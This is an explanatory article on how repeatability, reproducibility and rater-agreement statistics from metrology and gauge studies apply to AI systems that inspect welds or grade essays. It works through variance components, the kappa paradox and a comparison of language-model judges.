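# Repeatability standards for AI systems that make consequential judgments

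## What does it mean for a judgment to be repeatable?

Repeatability is how closely results agree when someone judges the same case again under the same conditions and within a short time. Manufacturers test their measuring instruments for it by having people measure the same parts several times. Researchers run a similar test on human raters by comparing the ratings that different people give the same cases. People now apply both kinds of test to AI judgment systems, which turn a case (an object, an image or a text) into a score or verdict that someone acts on.

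Suppose a model checks a photograph of a weld on a production line and passes the weld. Someone lifts the part out, puts it back and takes a second photograph, and the model rejects the weld. Or suppose a language model gives a school essay 4 marks out of 6 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon. Neither the weld nor the essay has changed, so if there is a right answer, at least one verdict in each pair is wrong. Without the second try, nobody would have noticed.

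AI systems that make consequential judgments are already in use. BMW uses cameras and AI models to check cars on its assembly lines for missing or wrongly fitted parts. LumineticsCore, made by Digital Diagnostics, uses photographs of the retina to decide whether a diabetic patient should see an eye specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images first. Texas has used an automated engine to score most written answers in its state school tests since the 2023–24 school year. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator that drafts awards in construction disputes argued on documents alone, and a human arbitrator reviews each draft.

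### The terms

The third edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology*, the standard dictionary of measurement science, defines precision as the closeness of agreement between values from repeated measurements of the same or similar objects under specified conditions (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012). Repeatability is precision when the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same over a short period of time. Reproducibility is precision when the locations, operators and measuring systems differ. People usually express either one as a standard deviation.

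If an inspection station passes a weld and then fails the same weld minutes later, the problem is repeatability. If one station passes it and another fails it, the problem is reproducibility. Metrologists use the term intermediate precision for the case in between, where the procedure and place stay the same but the measurements span a long period in which operators, calibrations or instruments may change. An example is a language-model judge that its vendor updates between the spring and autumn exams.

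According to JCGM's notes on these definitions, a condition counts as a repeatability condition only with respect to a specified set of conditions, and a specification for reproducibility should list what changed and what stayed fixed, as far as is practical. A claim that a system is repeatable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the conditions.

Repeatability and reproducibility concern only how well results agree with each other, while finding bias requires an outside reference value. JCGM defines bias as an estimate of systematic error, the part of the error that stays constant or changes predictably from one repeat to the next. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, gives the example of a thermometer that is consistent but biased because it always reads two degrees too high. A factory can get a reference value for a weld by cutting it open and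 looking. For an essay, the best reference is usually a mark that a panel of examiners has agreed on. Metrologists call this a conventional value, one that people attribute to a quantity by agreement for a given purpose.

In educational and psychological testing, validity means that a score measures what it is meant to measure. The closest idea in metrology is the measurand, the quantity someone intends to measure. An essay judge that rewards length could give an essay the same mark every time, match the panel's marks on average, and still be measuring length.

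Metrologists use the term "definitional uncertainty" for the uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of the measurand, the quantity being measured. JCGM treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity. It is small for "the longest crack in this weld, in millimetres" but large for "the quality of this essay". A better model will not reduce it, though a more detailed marking scheme might. If the scheme is vague, a judge that returns the same mark every time is only applying one possible reading of it consistently.

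The third edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* dates from 2008, with minor corrections in 2012, and was still current in January 2026. That month the committee decided to send a fourth edition to its member organisations for a six-month vote, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). For AI, the main novelty in the draft (ISO/IEC, 2026) is a chapter on nominal properties, which are categories without an order. Determining a nominal property, such as whether a weld defect is a crack or a pore, is an "examination" and not a measurement. Ordered grades remain quantities, so marking an essay from 1 to 6 is a measurement.

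The draft's twenty entries on examinations include uncertainty, calibration and traceability but not repeatability, although the clinical laboratory vocabulary from which most of the chapter was taken does include it. The entry for *repeatability condition* in IUPAC's international dictionary for chemists keeps the metrological list of conditions almost unchanged, but replaces "measurement" with "examination". A pass-or-reject verdict can therefore have a repeatability just as a length can, even if a standard deviation is no longer the natural way to express it.

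### What the AI vocabulary has instead

The corresponding dictionary for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). Its clause on trustworthiness has eighteen terms, but repeatability is not among them. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a page for ISO/IEC's working group on AI trustworthiness (JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3), reproduces the definitions. The closest term is reliability, the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". This is much looser than the metrological definition of repeatability. It lists no conditions, so a tester could not learn from it whether to use the same camera or a different one. The word "intended" also mixes correctness into consistency, which metrologists are careful to keep separate.

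The same clause defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". This resembles reproducibility, except that nobody can test all circumstances, whereas reproducibility requires only that the tester name the ones that changed. The AI standard defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of some objects, people or groups compared with others. A judge that marks every essay half a point too low is biased in the metrologist's sense but perhaps not in the AI standard's. If it marks only second-language writers too low, it is biased in both senses. Even the reference value can be wrong, because ISO/IEC defines "ground truth" as the value on a labelled item of data and notes that it need not match the value in the real world.

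These differences have already caused some confusion. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), an annex of definitions on the European Defence Agency's website, lists repeatability as a property of AI systems and credits the definition to ISO/IEC 22989. The wording recognisably comes from metrology, with the same operator, location and equipment over a short period of time. But the annex takes its definition of reproducibility from machine-learning research, as the degree to which engineers can rebuild a model from the same inputs by the same process and get the same or similar results. A vendor could truthfully report high reproducibility in that sense for a system whose verdict changes when a different camera is used.

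Metrologists have noticed the gap. One of JCGM's two working groups held a workshop on AI in November 2025. JCGM's minutes list among the main points the need for terminology that both the metrology and AI communities recognise, and the relevance of uncertainty when AI systems classify things.

### What to repeat when the instrument is software

To repeat a calliper measurement, an inspector closes the jaws on the part again. The angle and pressure differ slightly each time, and repeating the measurement shows how much those differences affect the reading. Rerunning a typical vision model on the same file introduces no such variation, because the model is deterministic once trained. If a tester runs one photograph of a weld through it a thousand times, every score will be the same and the standard deviation will be zero. That figure is correct but nearly worthless, because a model that computed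 its scores from an arbitrary scrambling of the pixels would also achieve it.

Suppose the model gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1 and passes the weld at 0.50 or above. An operator reloads the part before each of five photographs, and the scores are 0.53, 0.47, 0.55, 0.49 and 0.51. The standard deviation is about 0.03, and the weld passes three times out of five. Re-running the model on the first photograph would have produced 0.53 and a pass every time.

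Re-running treats the stored file as the object being measured, so it tests only the model. Re-presentation, which means putting the case before the system afresh, treats the weld as the object, so it also tests the lens, the lamp, the clamp and the effect of the line's vibration. A factory needs re-presentation because it has to decide whether to scrap the weld itself. Re-running still has a minor use as a software check. It can reveal that a server is loading the wrong model version, or that processors are adding numbers in a varying order and so producing slightly different scores.

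Language models usually generate text by choosing each successive piece at random according to computed probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When temperature is above zero, the same prompt can produce a different answer on every run, which Stanford AIMS Lab describes as the closest analogue to the classical error between test and retest. Re-running a language-model judge at such a setting can therefore reveal inconsistency. The tester has to open a new session for each run, because in a continuing conversation the first mark is part of the input for the second. The same problem arises with human examiners who remember their earlier mark.

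At temperature zero, most of that variation goes away. The tester also can't create a new input by capturing the essay again, as one could by rephotographing an object, because a typed essay is already a file. To present it afresh, the tester has to change something that shouldn't affect the judgment, such as the line breaks, the essay's place in a batch or the wording of the instructions. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a prompt's format can change a model's responses even at temperature zero. Strictly, though, new instructions are a changed condition, so the variation they cause falls under reproducibility. The metrological definition doesn't settle whether an essay with new line breaks counts as one of the "same or similar objects" or as a new condition.

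### From the factory study to an AI system

Factories separate these kinds of variation with a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, or gauge study. JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026), the documentation for a statistics program, describes the usual plan. The factory collects a random sample of parts across the whole range its process produces, picks several operators at random, and has each operator measure each part several times. Variation among one operator's repeated measurements of the same part counts as repeatability. Differences between operators count as reproducibility, including any tendency for one operator to disagree with the others on particular parts. To run such a study on an AI system, someone must first decide what will take the place of the part, the operator, the gauge and the repeated measurement.

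| Factory study | Vision system | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Object, such as a weld | Case, such as an essay |
| Operator | Camera or station | Prompt wording, or the model |
| Gauge | Model | Model version |
| Repeat | New photograph | New run |
| Repeatability: spread among repeats | Scores for one weld across new photographs at one station | Marks for one essay across new runs of one prompt |
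| Reproducibility: spread among operators | Scores for one weld across stations | Marks for one essay across prompts or models |

The tester chooses these assignments, and the result depends on them. Suppose a judge gives an essay 4, 4 and 4 under one wording of the instructions and 5, 5 and 5 under another. If the tester treats the wording as the operator, the repeatability standard deviation is zero and all the variation falls under reproducibility. Another tester might pick a wording at random for each run, because teachers will phrase their requests differently. The same six marks then count as six repeats, with a standard deviation of about 0.55 marks. A third tester, who uses only the first wording, finds no variation of either kind.

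The third choice, holding a source of variation fixed, is the dangerous one because it leaves that source's variation out of the total. In JMP's scheme, total measurement variation is the sum of repeatability and reproducibility, so moving variation from one heading to the other doesn't change the total.

Terms used to test vision systems are open to the same range of interpretation. Taking a "new photograph" may mean pressing the shutter again with the part still clamped, or removing the part and reloading it first. Only the second includes the effect of small shifts in position. A "station" may have its own lamp or rely on the hall's lighting. A vendor who wants to report little variation can choose from many definitions that look innocent.

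### What certification means

Certification of an AI judgment system is a statement, by a body that others have reason to trust, that a defined system met a defined criterion under defined conditions. TAID Working Group describes certification as a step that must happen before a system may go into operation. The term in the AI vocabulary that best describes what is being stated is "verification", which is confirmation by objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements. A note to that definition, as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3 reproduces it, adds that verification assures only that a product conforms to its specification. Validation separately addresses whether the system meets the requirements of a particular intended use.

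For the weld station, a body could certify that station 3, with model version 4.2 and its own lamp, gave the same verdict both times on at least 98 of 100 welds that an operator loaded and photographed twice within an hour. Someone else could repeat that test and find the statement false. Nobody could do that with "the system gives consistent results", because it specifies no system version, number or conditions. However, the precise statement covers only what it specifies. If the factory changes the lamp or the vendor updates the model, the system on the line is no longer the one that passed. The owner of a calliper would normally know about such a change, but a school that rents a language model over the internet may not.

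## How does a gauge study separate measurement error from real differences?

In a gauge study, several operators measure the same parts repeatedly. Because the parts don't change, any spread among the readings of one part must come from the measurement. Differences between the averages of different parts come mostly from the parts. Many factories take the method from *Measurement Systems Analysis* (4th ed., 2010), a manual that the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) publishes for American carmakers and their suppliers.

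### The crossed design

Suppose a factory uses automated cameras to measure the length of a weld at three stations, which count as the operators in the study. A tester picks 10 parts and has each station measure each part three times, for 90 readings. AIAG's main example also uses 10 parts, three operators and three repeats. Vision Systems Design's *Gage R & R Studies in Machine Vision* (2022), an article by a supplier of inspection cameras, gives the same plan for vision systems.

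Statisticians call this design crossed because every station measures every part. It works only if measuring doesn't change the part, so it suits photographing a weld but not cutting one open. For destructive tests, AIAG suggests treating a set of nearly identical parts as one part, so any differences among them count as measurement error.

A worker removes and reloads the part before every photograph. Hoffa and Laux (2007) describe in *Gauge R&R* how much this reloading can matter. They were helping Accumold, a maker of tiny plastic parts, choose a new measuring system. One optical system gave such variable readings in ordinary use that they stopped collecting data. When they taped a single part to the stage and measured it ten times, the readings varied by less than a nanometre.

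AIAG allows testers to ignore differences between operators when the operator only pushes a button to get a number. That may be reasonable for a single automated camera, but three stations each have their own lens, lamp and clamp, so the tester still has to compare the stations.

The order of measurement should be random. AIAG suggests writing each combination of operator and part on a slip of paper and drawing the slips from a hat. For the welds there are 30 slips, and the tester draws the full set three times. Suppose one station's lamp dims during the day. If that station measured weld 1 in the morning and weld 10 in the afternoon, the dimming would look like a difference between the welds. When the order is random, most of the dimming's effect is counted as measurement error.

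AIAG also advises that operators shouldn't know which part they are measuring, since someone who remembers an earlier reading may repeat it. Camera software normally doesn't remember earlier readings, but the worker who loads the parts might take unusual care during a test. For later checks on a gauge already in use, AIAG suggests having people measure without knowing about the test.

The parts must span the range the factory normally produces, because the tester will compare the measurement error with the differences between parts. Ten welds from one box would probably be too alike. AIAG suggests taking one part a day for several days.

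### From readings to variance components

The standard model treats each reading, Y, as a sum of five terms:

Y = mean + part + operator + part-by-operator + error

Suppose the average weld is 40 mm long and weld 7 is 1.2 mm longer. Station B reads 0.1 mm high on average, but its readings of weld 7 are 0.2 mm lower than that offset predicts, perhaps because its lamp glares off that weld's surface. In this photograph the part sits slightly askew, which adds 0.3 mm. The reading is 40 + 1.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 41.4 mm. The −0.2 is the part-by-operator term, or interaction, which is the difference between a station's offset on a particular part and its average offset.

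The tester can't split the single reading of 41.4 into its terms, but can use 90 readings to estimate how much each term varies. The model treats the last four terms as random quantities, each normally distributed around zero with its own variance. If the terms are also independent, the variance of a reading is the sum of their four variances.

Analysis of variance estimates them from four "mean squares", all in square millimetres here:

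- **Error, 0.05.** The tester takes the variance of the three repeats for each of the 30 combinations of weld and station, and averages the 30 results.
- **Parts, 8.30.** This is the variance among the ten weld averages, multiplied by 9 because each average comes from nine readings.
- **Stations, 0.71.** This is the variance among the three station averages, multiplied by 30 for the same reason.
- **Interaction, 0.11.** The tester removes the part and station effects from the 30 combination averages and multiplies the variance that remains by 3.

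AIAG's formulas convert the mean squares into variance components. The degrees of freedom in the table are the number of independent comparisons used to calculate each mean square, so three stations give only two.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component (mm²) | Standard deviation (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 9 | 8.30 | (8.30 − 0.11) ÷ (3 × 3) = 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Stations | 2 | 0.71 | (0.71 − 0.11) ÷ (10 × 3) = 0.02 | 0.14 |
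| Interaction | 18 | 0.11 | (0.11 − 0.05) ÷ 3 = 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Error | 60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The subtractions remove measurement error that remains in the averages. For example, the variance among the ten weld averages is 8.30 ÷ 9, or about 0.92. If all ten welds were the same length, measurement error would still give their averages a variance of about 0.11 ÷ 9, or 0.01. The remaining 0.91 is the estimate of real differences. The main advantage of crossing is that a station that reads high on every weld doesn't affect this estimate, because all three stations contribute equally to every weld's average.

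Measurement error includes everything except the parts: 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.09 mm². Its standard deviation is the square root, 0.30 mm.

An engineer can use the components to decide what to fix. Averaging several photographs from one station shrinks only the error component. With four photographs per weld, the standard deviation of measurement error falls from 0.30 to 0.23 mm, but even a thousand would leave 0.20 mm from the stations and the interaction. Adjusting the stations so that their averages match would instead remove the station component and reduce the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.26 mm.

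The tester should check that the interaction component isn't due to chance before relying on it. Here the interaction mean square is 2.2 times the error mean square. If there were no interaction, a ratio that large would occur in only about one in a hundred studies, so the tester keeps the term. In AIAG's example, the ratio is 0.43, and the formula would give an impossible negative variance. AIAG sets that interaction to zero and merges its mean square with the error.

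The model also assumes that the error is equally large everywhere, which may not be true. In AIAG's data, the range of operator B's three readings of a part averages 0.51, while operator A's averages 0.18. The analysis still gives a single repeatability standard deviation, 0.20, for all operators. AIAG also plots the raw readings, which makes the difference visible. The same problem could arise with a camera that measures dull welds consistently but shiny ones erratically.

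### Four ratios from one error

Whether an error of 0.30 mm is large depends on the comparison, and testers commonly report four ratios. In the weld example, the total variance is 0.91 + 0.09 = 1.00 mm², so the total standard deviation is 1.00 mm.

| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge ratio | 0.30 ÷ 1.00 | 30% |
| Share of variance | 0.09 ÷ 1.00 | 9% |
| Number of distinct categories | 1.41 × 0.95 ÷ 0.30 = 4.5, rounded down | 4 |
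| Ratio to tolerance | 6 × 0.30 ÷ 12 | 15% |

Measurement's share of the variance is the square of the gauge ratio, so a share of 9% and a gauge ratio of 30% describe the same result. The shares of variance add up to 100%, with 91% for the parts and 9% for measurement, but the ratios of standard deviations, 95% and 30%, do not. If someone quotes a percentage without saying which measure it is, a buyer could mistake the 9% for a gauge ratio and think the cameras more than three times as precise as they are. The station's gauge ratio of 30% is at the top of the range that AIAG considers possibly acceptable.

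The number of distinct categories is roughly how many groups, from short to long, the cameras can reliably tell apart among the factory's welds. It is another form of the gauge ratio. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) shows that it depends only on the ratio of part variance to measurement variance. AIAG recommends at least five categories, and five corresponds to a gauge ratio of about 27%.

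Rounding down can make a small difference look important. AIAG analyses its 90 example readings both by analysis of variance and by an older method, simple enough to do by hand, that can't estimate the interaction. The older method gives 5.09 categories and the analysis of variance gives 4.86, which are reported as five and four.

Only the ratio to tolerance adds new information, because it depends on the lengths that the customer will accept. Suppose the customer accepts lengths from 34 to 46 mm, a tolerance of 12 mm. In a normal distribution, a band six standard deviations wide contains 99.73% of the errors. Here that band is 1.8 mm wide, or 15% of the tolerance. Some testers, including Hoffa and Laux, multiply the standard deviation by 5.15 instead of 6, which covers 99% of the errors and would give 13% for the same cameras. A report that omits the multiplier is therefore hard to compare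 with others.

A factory that wants to separate acceptable welds from unacceptable ones needs the ratio to tolerance. If it wants to notice small changes in its welding, it needs the gauge ratio or the number of categories. Suppose the factory improves its welding until the lengths vary half as much. The cameras' measurement error is unchanged, so the ratio to tolerance stays at 15%, but the gauge ratio rises from 30% to 53% and the number of categories falls from 4 to 2.

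A narrow sample of parts has the same effect. At Accumold, one candidate system had a ratio to tolerance of 14.65%, well within the company's limit of 30%. Yet it resolved only one distinct category, which would normally mean it couldn't distinguish the parts. All ten parts had come from a single cavity of one mould at one time, so they differed little. For a later study, Hoffa and Laux used parts made in all four cavities over three months.

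A tester can also make the gauge ratio look better than it should by using parts that vary more than usual. If the ten welds had a standard deviation of 3 mm instead of 0.95 mm, the same cameras with the same error would get a gauge ratio of 10%. AIAG warns that a supplier may deliberately make parts for the study that fall outside the normal range. To interpret a gauge ratio for an AI system, a reader therefore needs to know where the test cases came from.

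These ratios don't measure the proportion of welds that will get the wrong verdict, which depends on how many welds are close to a limit. With an error of 0.30 mm, a weld that is really 45.7 mm long will read above 46 mm, and so fail, about 16% of the time, while a 45 mm weld will almost never fail. Jiang and Yang repeat a recommendation from earlier researchers to examine the risk of wrong verdicts separately.

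### Why three stations are too few

All of these results are estimates, and another study of the same system would give somewhat different ones. A 90% confidence interval is a range that a tester calculates by a method that captures the true value in 90% of studies. AIAG gives such intervals for the standard deviations in its example:

| Component | Estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
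| Repeatability | 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.23 |
| Reproducibility | 0.23 | 0.13 to 1.00 |
| All measurement error | 0.30 | 0.24 to 1.03 |

The study measures repeatability well because it includes repeat measurements for every part and operator. But it estimates reproducibility from just three people. If they happen to work alike, the study will overstate how consistent operators are in general.

The weld example has the same weakness. *Measurement System Analysis and Gauge Repeatability and Reproducibility Studies* (Mylonakou, 2024) includes a table of modified large-sample interval formulas for this kind of study. For the welds, they give a 90% interval of 0.26 to 0.73 mm for the standard deviation of measurement error. If the part variance is 0.91, the gauge ratio could be anything from about 26% to 61%. A certificate that stated only "30%" would leave out most of the tester's uncertainty.

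More parts or more repeats barely help, because they add data only about the same three stations. Doubling the number of parts to 20 would reduce the upper limit from 0.73 to about 0.70 mm, while using six stations with the same mean squares would reduce it to 0.41 mm. Hoffa and Laux cite advice from Burdick and colleagues to use at least six operators, but used only two in their first studies because the equipment took so long to set up.

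AIAG's formulas treat the stations as a random sample from a larger group. If the factory owns only these three stations and wants to know only about them, it doesn't need to estimate how others would perform, and most of the uncertainty disappears. A vendor that tests three stations and sells three hundred still has to estimate how the untested ones would perform, as does anyone certifying the vendor's product as a type.

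### Pass/fail gauges

Many inspection systems return only a pass or a fail. AIAG says its methods for splitting variance can't evaluate these systems, because a pass or a fail isn't a numerical measurement. Testers instead count how often the verdicts agree with each other and with a reference.

In AIAG's example, three operators each judge 50 parts three times. The team chose about half of the parts to be at or near one of the two limits, where mistakes happen. All nine verdicts agree on 39 of the 50 parts, or 78%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 89%. AIAG also calculates kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. A more precise instrument then supplies the correct answers. Operator B gives the correct verdict all three times on 45 parts, and operator C on 40. B passes bad parts 6.3% of the time and rejects good parts 2.0% of the time, while C's rates are 12.5% and 8.8%.

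These percentages depend heavily on which parts are tested. AIAG points out that if the process were good enough to produce nothing near the limits, all three operators would make no mistakes, even though their skill had not changed. A vendor of an inspection model could get the same result by testing it on obvious cases.

The proportion of bad parts also affects how many of the rejected parts are actually bad. In AIAG's sample, roughly a third of the parts are bad, and B catches about 94% of them. AIAG then considers a process where only 0.27% of parts are bad. Although B rarely rejects good parts, there would be so many of them that only about one in nine of the parts B rejected would be bad.

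A tester can sometimes estimate the size of the measurement error from verdicts. AIAG sorts the 50 parts by their precisely measured size and finds the zone around each limit where the verdicts disagree. The average width of the two zones is 24% of the tolerance. This is close to the true error AIAG used to generate the data, which was 25% of the tolerance when spread over six standard deviations.

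Another of AIAG's methods suits automatic inspection because it requires many repeats. The tester runs at least eight parts of known size through the gauge 20 times each and counts how often each one passes. In the manual's example, the lower limit is −0.010. A part at −0.014 passes 3 times out of 20, one at −0.012 passes 8 times, and one at −0.011 passes 16 times. A curve fitted to all the counts crosses 50% at −0.0123, so the gauge's cutoff is 0.0023 too low. The steepness of the curve shows how repeatable the gauge is. A tester could use the same method on a vision system that only passes or fails welds, provided someone had measured the welds in a better way.

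If a model calculates a score before it gives a verdict, the tester should record the score. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 would both produce a pass, and a study of verdicts alone would treat them as identical.

### The manuals

A gauge study uses no reference values, so it can't detect bias. AIAG handles bias in separate studies, and Vision Systems Design recommends doing a bias study before the gauge study. In that study, a single operator measures one calibrated reference object at least 30 times, and the tester compares the average with the known value.

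German carmakers combine the sources of error in one calculation, using the VDA 5 guide from the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA). The third edition dates from July 2021, according to *VDA 5*, a brochure from the association's quality management centre (VDA QMC). Lay (2025), in *AIAG–VDA Convergence*, says the guide builds on ISO 22514-7, an international standard on the capability of measurement processes. The tester lists every source of uncertainty in an uncertainty budget, including calibration and temperature, which the gauge ratio leaves out.

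Suppose calibration adds 0.10 mm of uncertainty to the weld measurements and temperature adds 0.15 mm. Combining these with the 0.30 mm from the gauge study gives a total of √(0.30² + 0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.35 mm. The tester doubles this to get an "expanded" uncertainty of 0.70 mm, which covers about 95% of errors. A band of 0.70 mm either side of a reading is 1.4 mm wide, or about 12% of the tolerance. This is lower than the gauge study's 15%, despite including two more sources of error, because the band is four standard deviations wide and the one in AIAG's ratio is six.

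A supplier that sells to both American and German carmakers may have to deal with both systems. The two associations have been merging their manuals, starting in 2019 with a joint handbook on analysing possible failures. In May 2024, VDA QMC (2024) listed a project group for harmonising AIAG's measurement manual with VDA 5. It expected the group to have a general concept in the third quarter of 2024 and to finish its work in the second quarter of 2025.

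On 1 July 2026 the associations published a joint manual on statistical process control, the methods for monitoring whether production stays stable. AIAG's announcement, *International Cooperation for Higher Quality* (2026), describes it as the second of the industry's core tools to be harmonised, and still refers to the measurement methods as "MSA/VDA 5". No joint measurement manual appears to have followed by early December 2026. AIAG's own measurement manual, from 2010, was still on sale in 2026, and *AIAG*, a page on the web store of the American standards body ANSI, lists it among the group's best-sellers.

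## What do agreement statistics between raters add?

Gauge studies don't apply to categories without an order, so *Measurement system analysis for categorical data* (2007) offers kappa instead. Kappa comes from research on human raters, such as psychiatrists who sort the same patients into diagnoses. Researchers in that field use the intraclass correlation (ICC) for numerical scores, but the ICC is a gauge study's result in another form. The statistics for verdicts do add something new, though they can contradict each other when failures are rare.

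### Correcting for chance

Suppose stations A and B judge the same 100 welds and give the same verdict on 94 of them. Some of that agreement would occur even if the stations ignored the welds. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, removes it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the stations would agree if each kept its own pass rate but gave its verdicts independently of the other. Suppose the two stations inspect the same 100 welds. They agree on 94, passing 47 and failing 47, and disagree on six, three each way. Each station passes half the welds, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.88. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

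Now suppose the factory makes better welds. Both stations pass 92 and both fail two, and each again passes three that the other fails. They still agree on 94 welds, but each now passes 95%. Chance agreement rises to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa falls to 0.035 ÷ 0.095 = 0.37.

### When failures are rare

This drop is known as the kappa paradox. Gwet (2008) analysed it in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, using a simple model in which each rater is equally accurate on good and bad cases and the raters' errors are independent. If two inspectors are each right 97% of the time, they agree on about 94% of parts, however many are bad. But for the same inspectors, Gwet's formula gives a kappa of 0.88 when half the parts are bad and 0.37 when 2% are.

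Gwet blames the way kappa estimates chance agreement. Cohen's calculation allows for chance on every case, whereas Gwet assumes that raters guess only on some cases and are right on the rest. If a rater guesses by tossing a coin, the two raters agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from the mix of verdicts. If π is the average proportion of cases that the raters pass, the estimate is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when they pass half the cases and 0 when they pass all or none. Chance agreement is half of that, and the resulting coefficient is called AC1:

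AC1 = (observed agreement − 2π(1 − π)) ÷ (1 − 2π(1 − π))

For the better welds, π is 0.95 and chance agreement is only 0.095, so AC1 is 0.845 ÷ 0.905 = 0.93. The third row of the table shows a worse pair of stations, which each reject five welds, with no weld rejected by both.

| Both pass | Both fail | Disagree | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 47 | 6 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
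| 92 | 2 | 6 | 94% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

The third pair has the lowest agreement possible for stations that each reject 5% of welds, yet its AC1 is 0.89. Vach and Gerke (2023) explain why in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. AC1 subtracts 2π(1 − π) for chance agreement, but this is also the probability that two independent raters with the same pass rate will *disagree*. For the better welds it is 0.095, which is 1 minus Cohen's 0.905. As failures get rarer, chance agreement rises, but AC1 subtracts less for it. Two stations that each rejected a random 5% of welds would have an AC1 of about 0.90 and a kappa of 0.

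A rater can miss every rare failure and still get a high AC1. If an expert rejects five welds in 100 and a vision system rejects none, AC1 is 0.95 and kappa is 0.

Gwet's opening example has the same weakness. Two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. They agree that 118 are positive and disagree on the other seven, so they never agree on a negative case. Gwet considers these raters obviously reliable and faults the older statistics because one of them comes out slightly below zero. But if the purpose of the rating is to find the negatives, that statistic seems closer to the truth.

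Gwet also argues that AC1 is less biased than competing statistics. Vach and Gerke reply that the "true" value in that comparison comes from Gwet's own model of guessing, so AC1 was bound to do well. Guessing by coin toss is also a doubtful assumption for AI. A vision model trained mostly on good welds may well tend to guess "pass" when the photograph is unclear.

Kappa's fall seems less paradoxical if we count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0 and look at the variance of the verdicts. In the first row of the table, the variance is 0.25, of which 0.22 is common to both stations and 0.03 is error. In the second row, it is 0.0475, of which 0.0175 is common and 0.03 is error. Kappa is the common share of the variance, so it falls from 0.22 ÷ 0.25 = 0.88 to 0.0175 ÷ 0.0475 = 0.37. The error is the same in both rows, but the welds differ less in the second. Better welding raised the gauge ratio of unchanged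 cameras for the same reason. Stanford AIMS Lab also treats kappa as a reliability coefficient for raters who give categories.

The high AC1 therefore reflects how seldom the inspectors make mistakes, while the low kappa reflects how little a rejection can be trusted when few parts are bad. If a tester publishes the counts of joint passes, joint fails and disagreements, readers can calculate both statistics. The counts in the second row also show that when one station rejected a weld, the other confirmed the rejection only two times out of five.

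Rare failures also make kappa imprecise. If the stations had agreed to reject two of the six disputed welds, one from each side, kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.65 in the second row but only from 0.88 to 0.92 in the first. Testers can add bad parts to the sample, as AIAG does, but the resulting kappa doesn't apply to normal production. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that non-random samples can substantially bias the estimated agreement.

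### Ordered grades and missing ratings

When raters use the categories about equally often, the choice of coefficient hardly matters. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a handbook chapter, gives an example in which two raters agree on 75 of 100 cases and use both categories often. Kappa is 0.51, and AC1 and Scott's pi are both 0.50. Scott's pi differs from kappa by using the raters' average rate for each category instead of each rater's own.

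Krippendorff's alpha uses the same averaged rates as Scott's pi, with a small correction that shrinks as the number of cases grows. It is usually written as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Its main advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. A school could use it when each essay goes to two examiners out of a pool of ten. It doesn't solve the problem of rare failures, and for the second row of the table it is 0.37, the same as kappa.

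Alpha can also allow for the size of a disagreement. Ordinary kappa treats marks of 4 and 5 as being as serious a disagreement as marks of 1 and 6. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 6, linear weights give a difference of one mark a fifth of the maximum penalty, and quadratic weights give it a twenty-fifth. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes AC2 as the weighted version of AC1.

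Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, chose AC2 for evaluating legal AI at Bloomberg. They tested systems that retrieve legal documents and write an answer from them, using 117 queries typical of lawyers and librarians. Human raters and six now-superseded language-model judges scored the relevance of retrieved passages from 1 to 4. The table shows how well four of the judges matched the humans. Spearman's correlation compares only the order in which two raters rank the cases.

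| Judge | Same mark | Kappa | Alpha | AC2, linear | AC2, quadratic | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 42% | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40% | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26% | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

A vendor of GPT-4o's verdicts could quote an agreement figure from 0.35 to 0.78 for the same marks, depending on the agreement statistic used. Pradhan and colleagues prefer AC2 because alpha can understate agreement when one mark dominates. Their data don't really test this. GPT-4o ranks first and Mistral second on both alpha and quadratic AC2, so either statistic would have led to the same choice of judge. The most lopsided ratings they report are for hallucinations, where the system makes things up, but they give no agreement figures for those.

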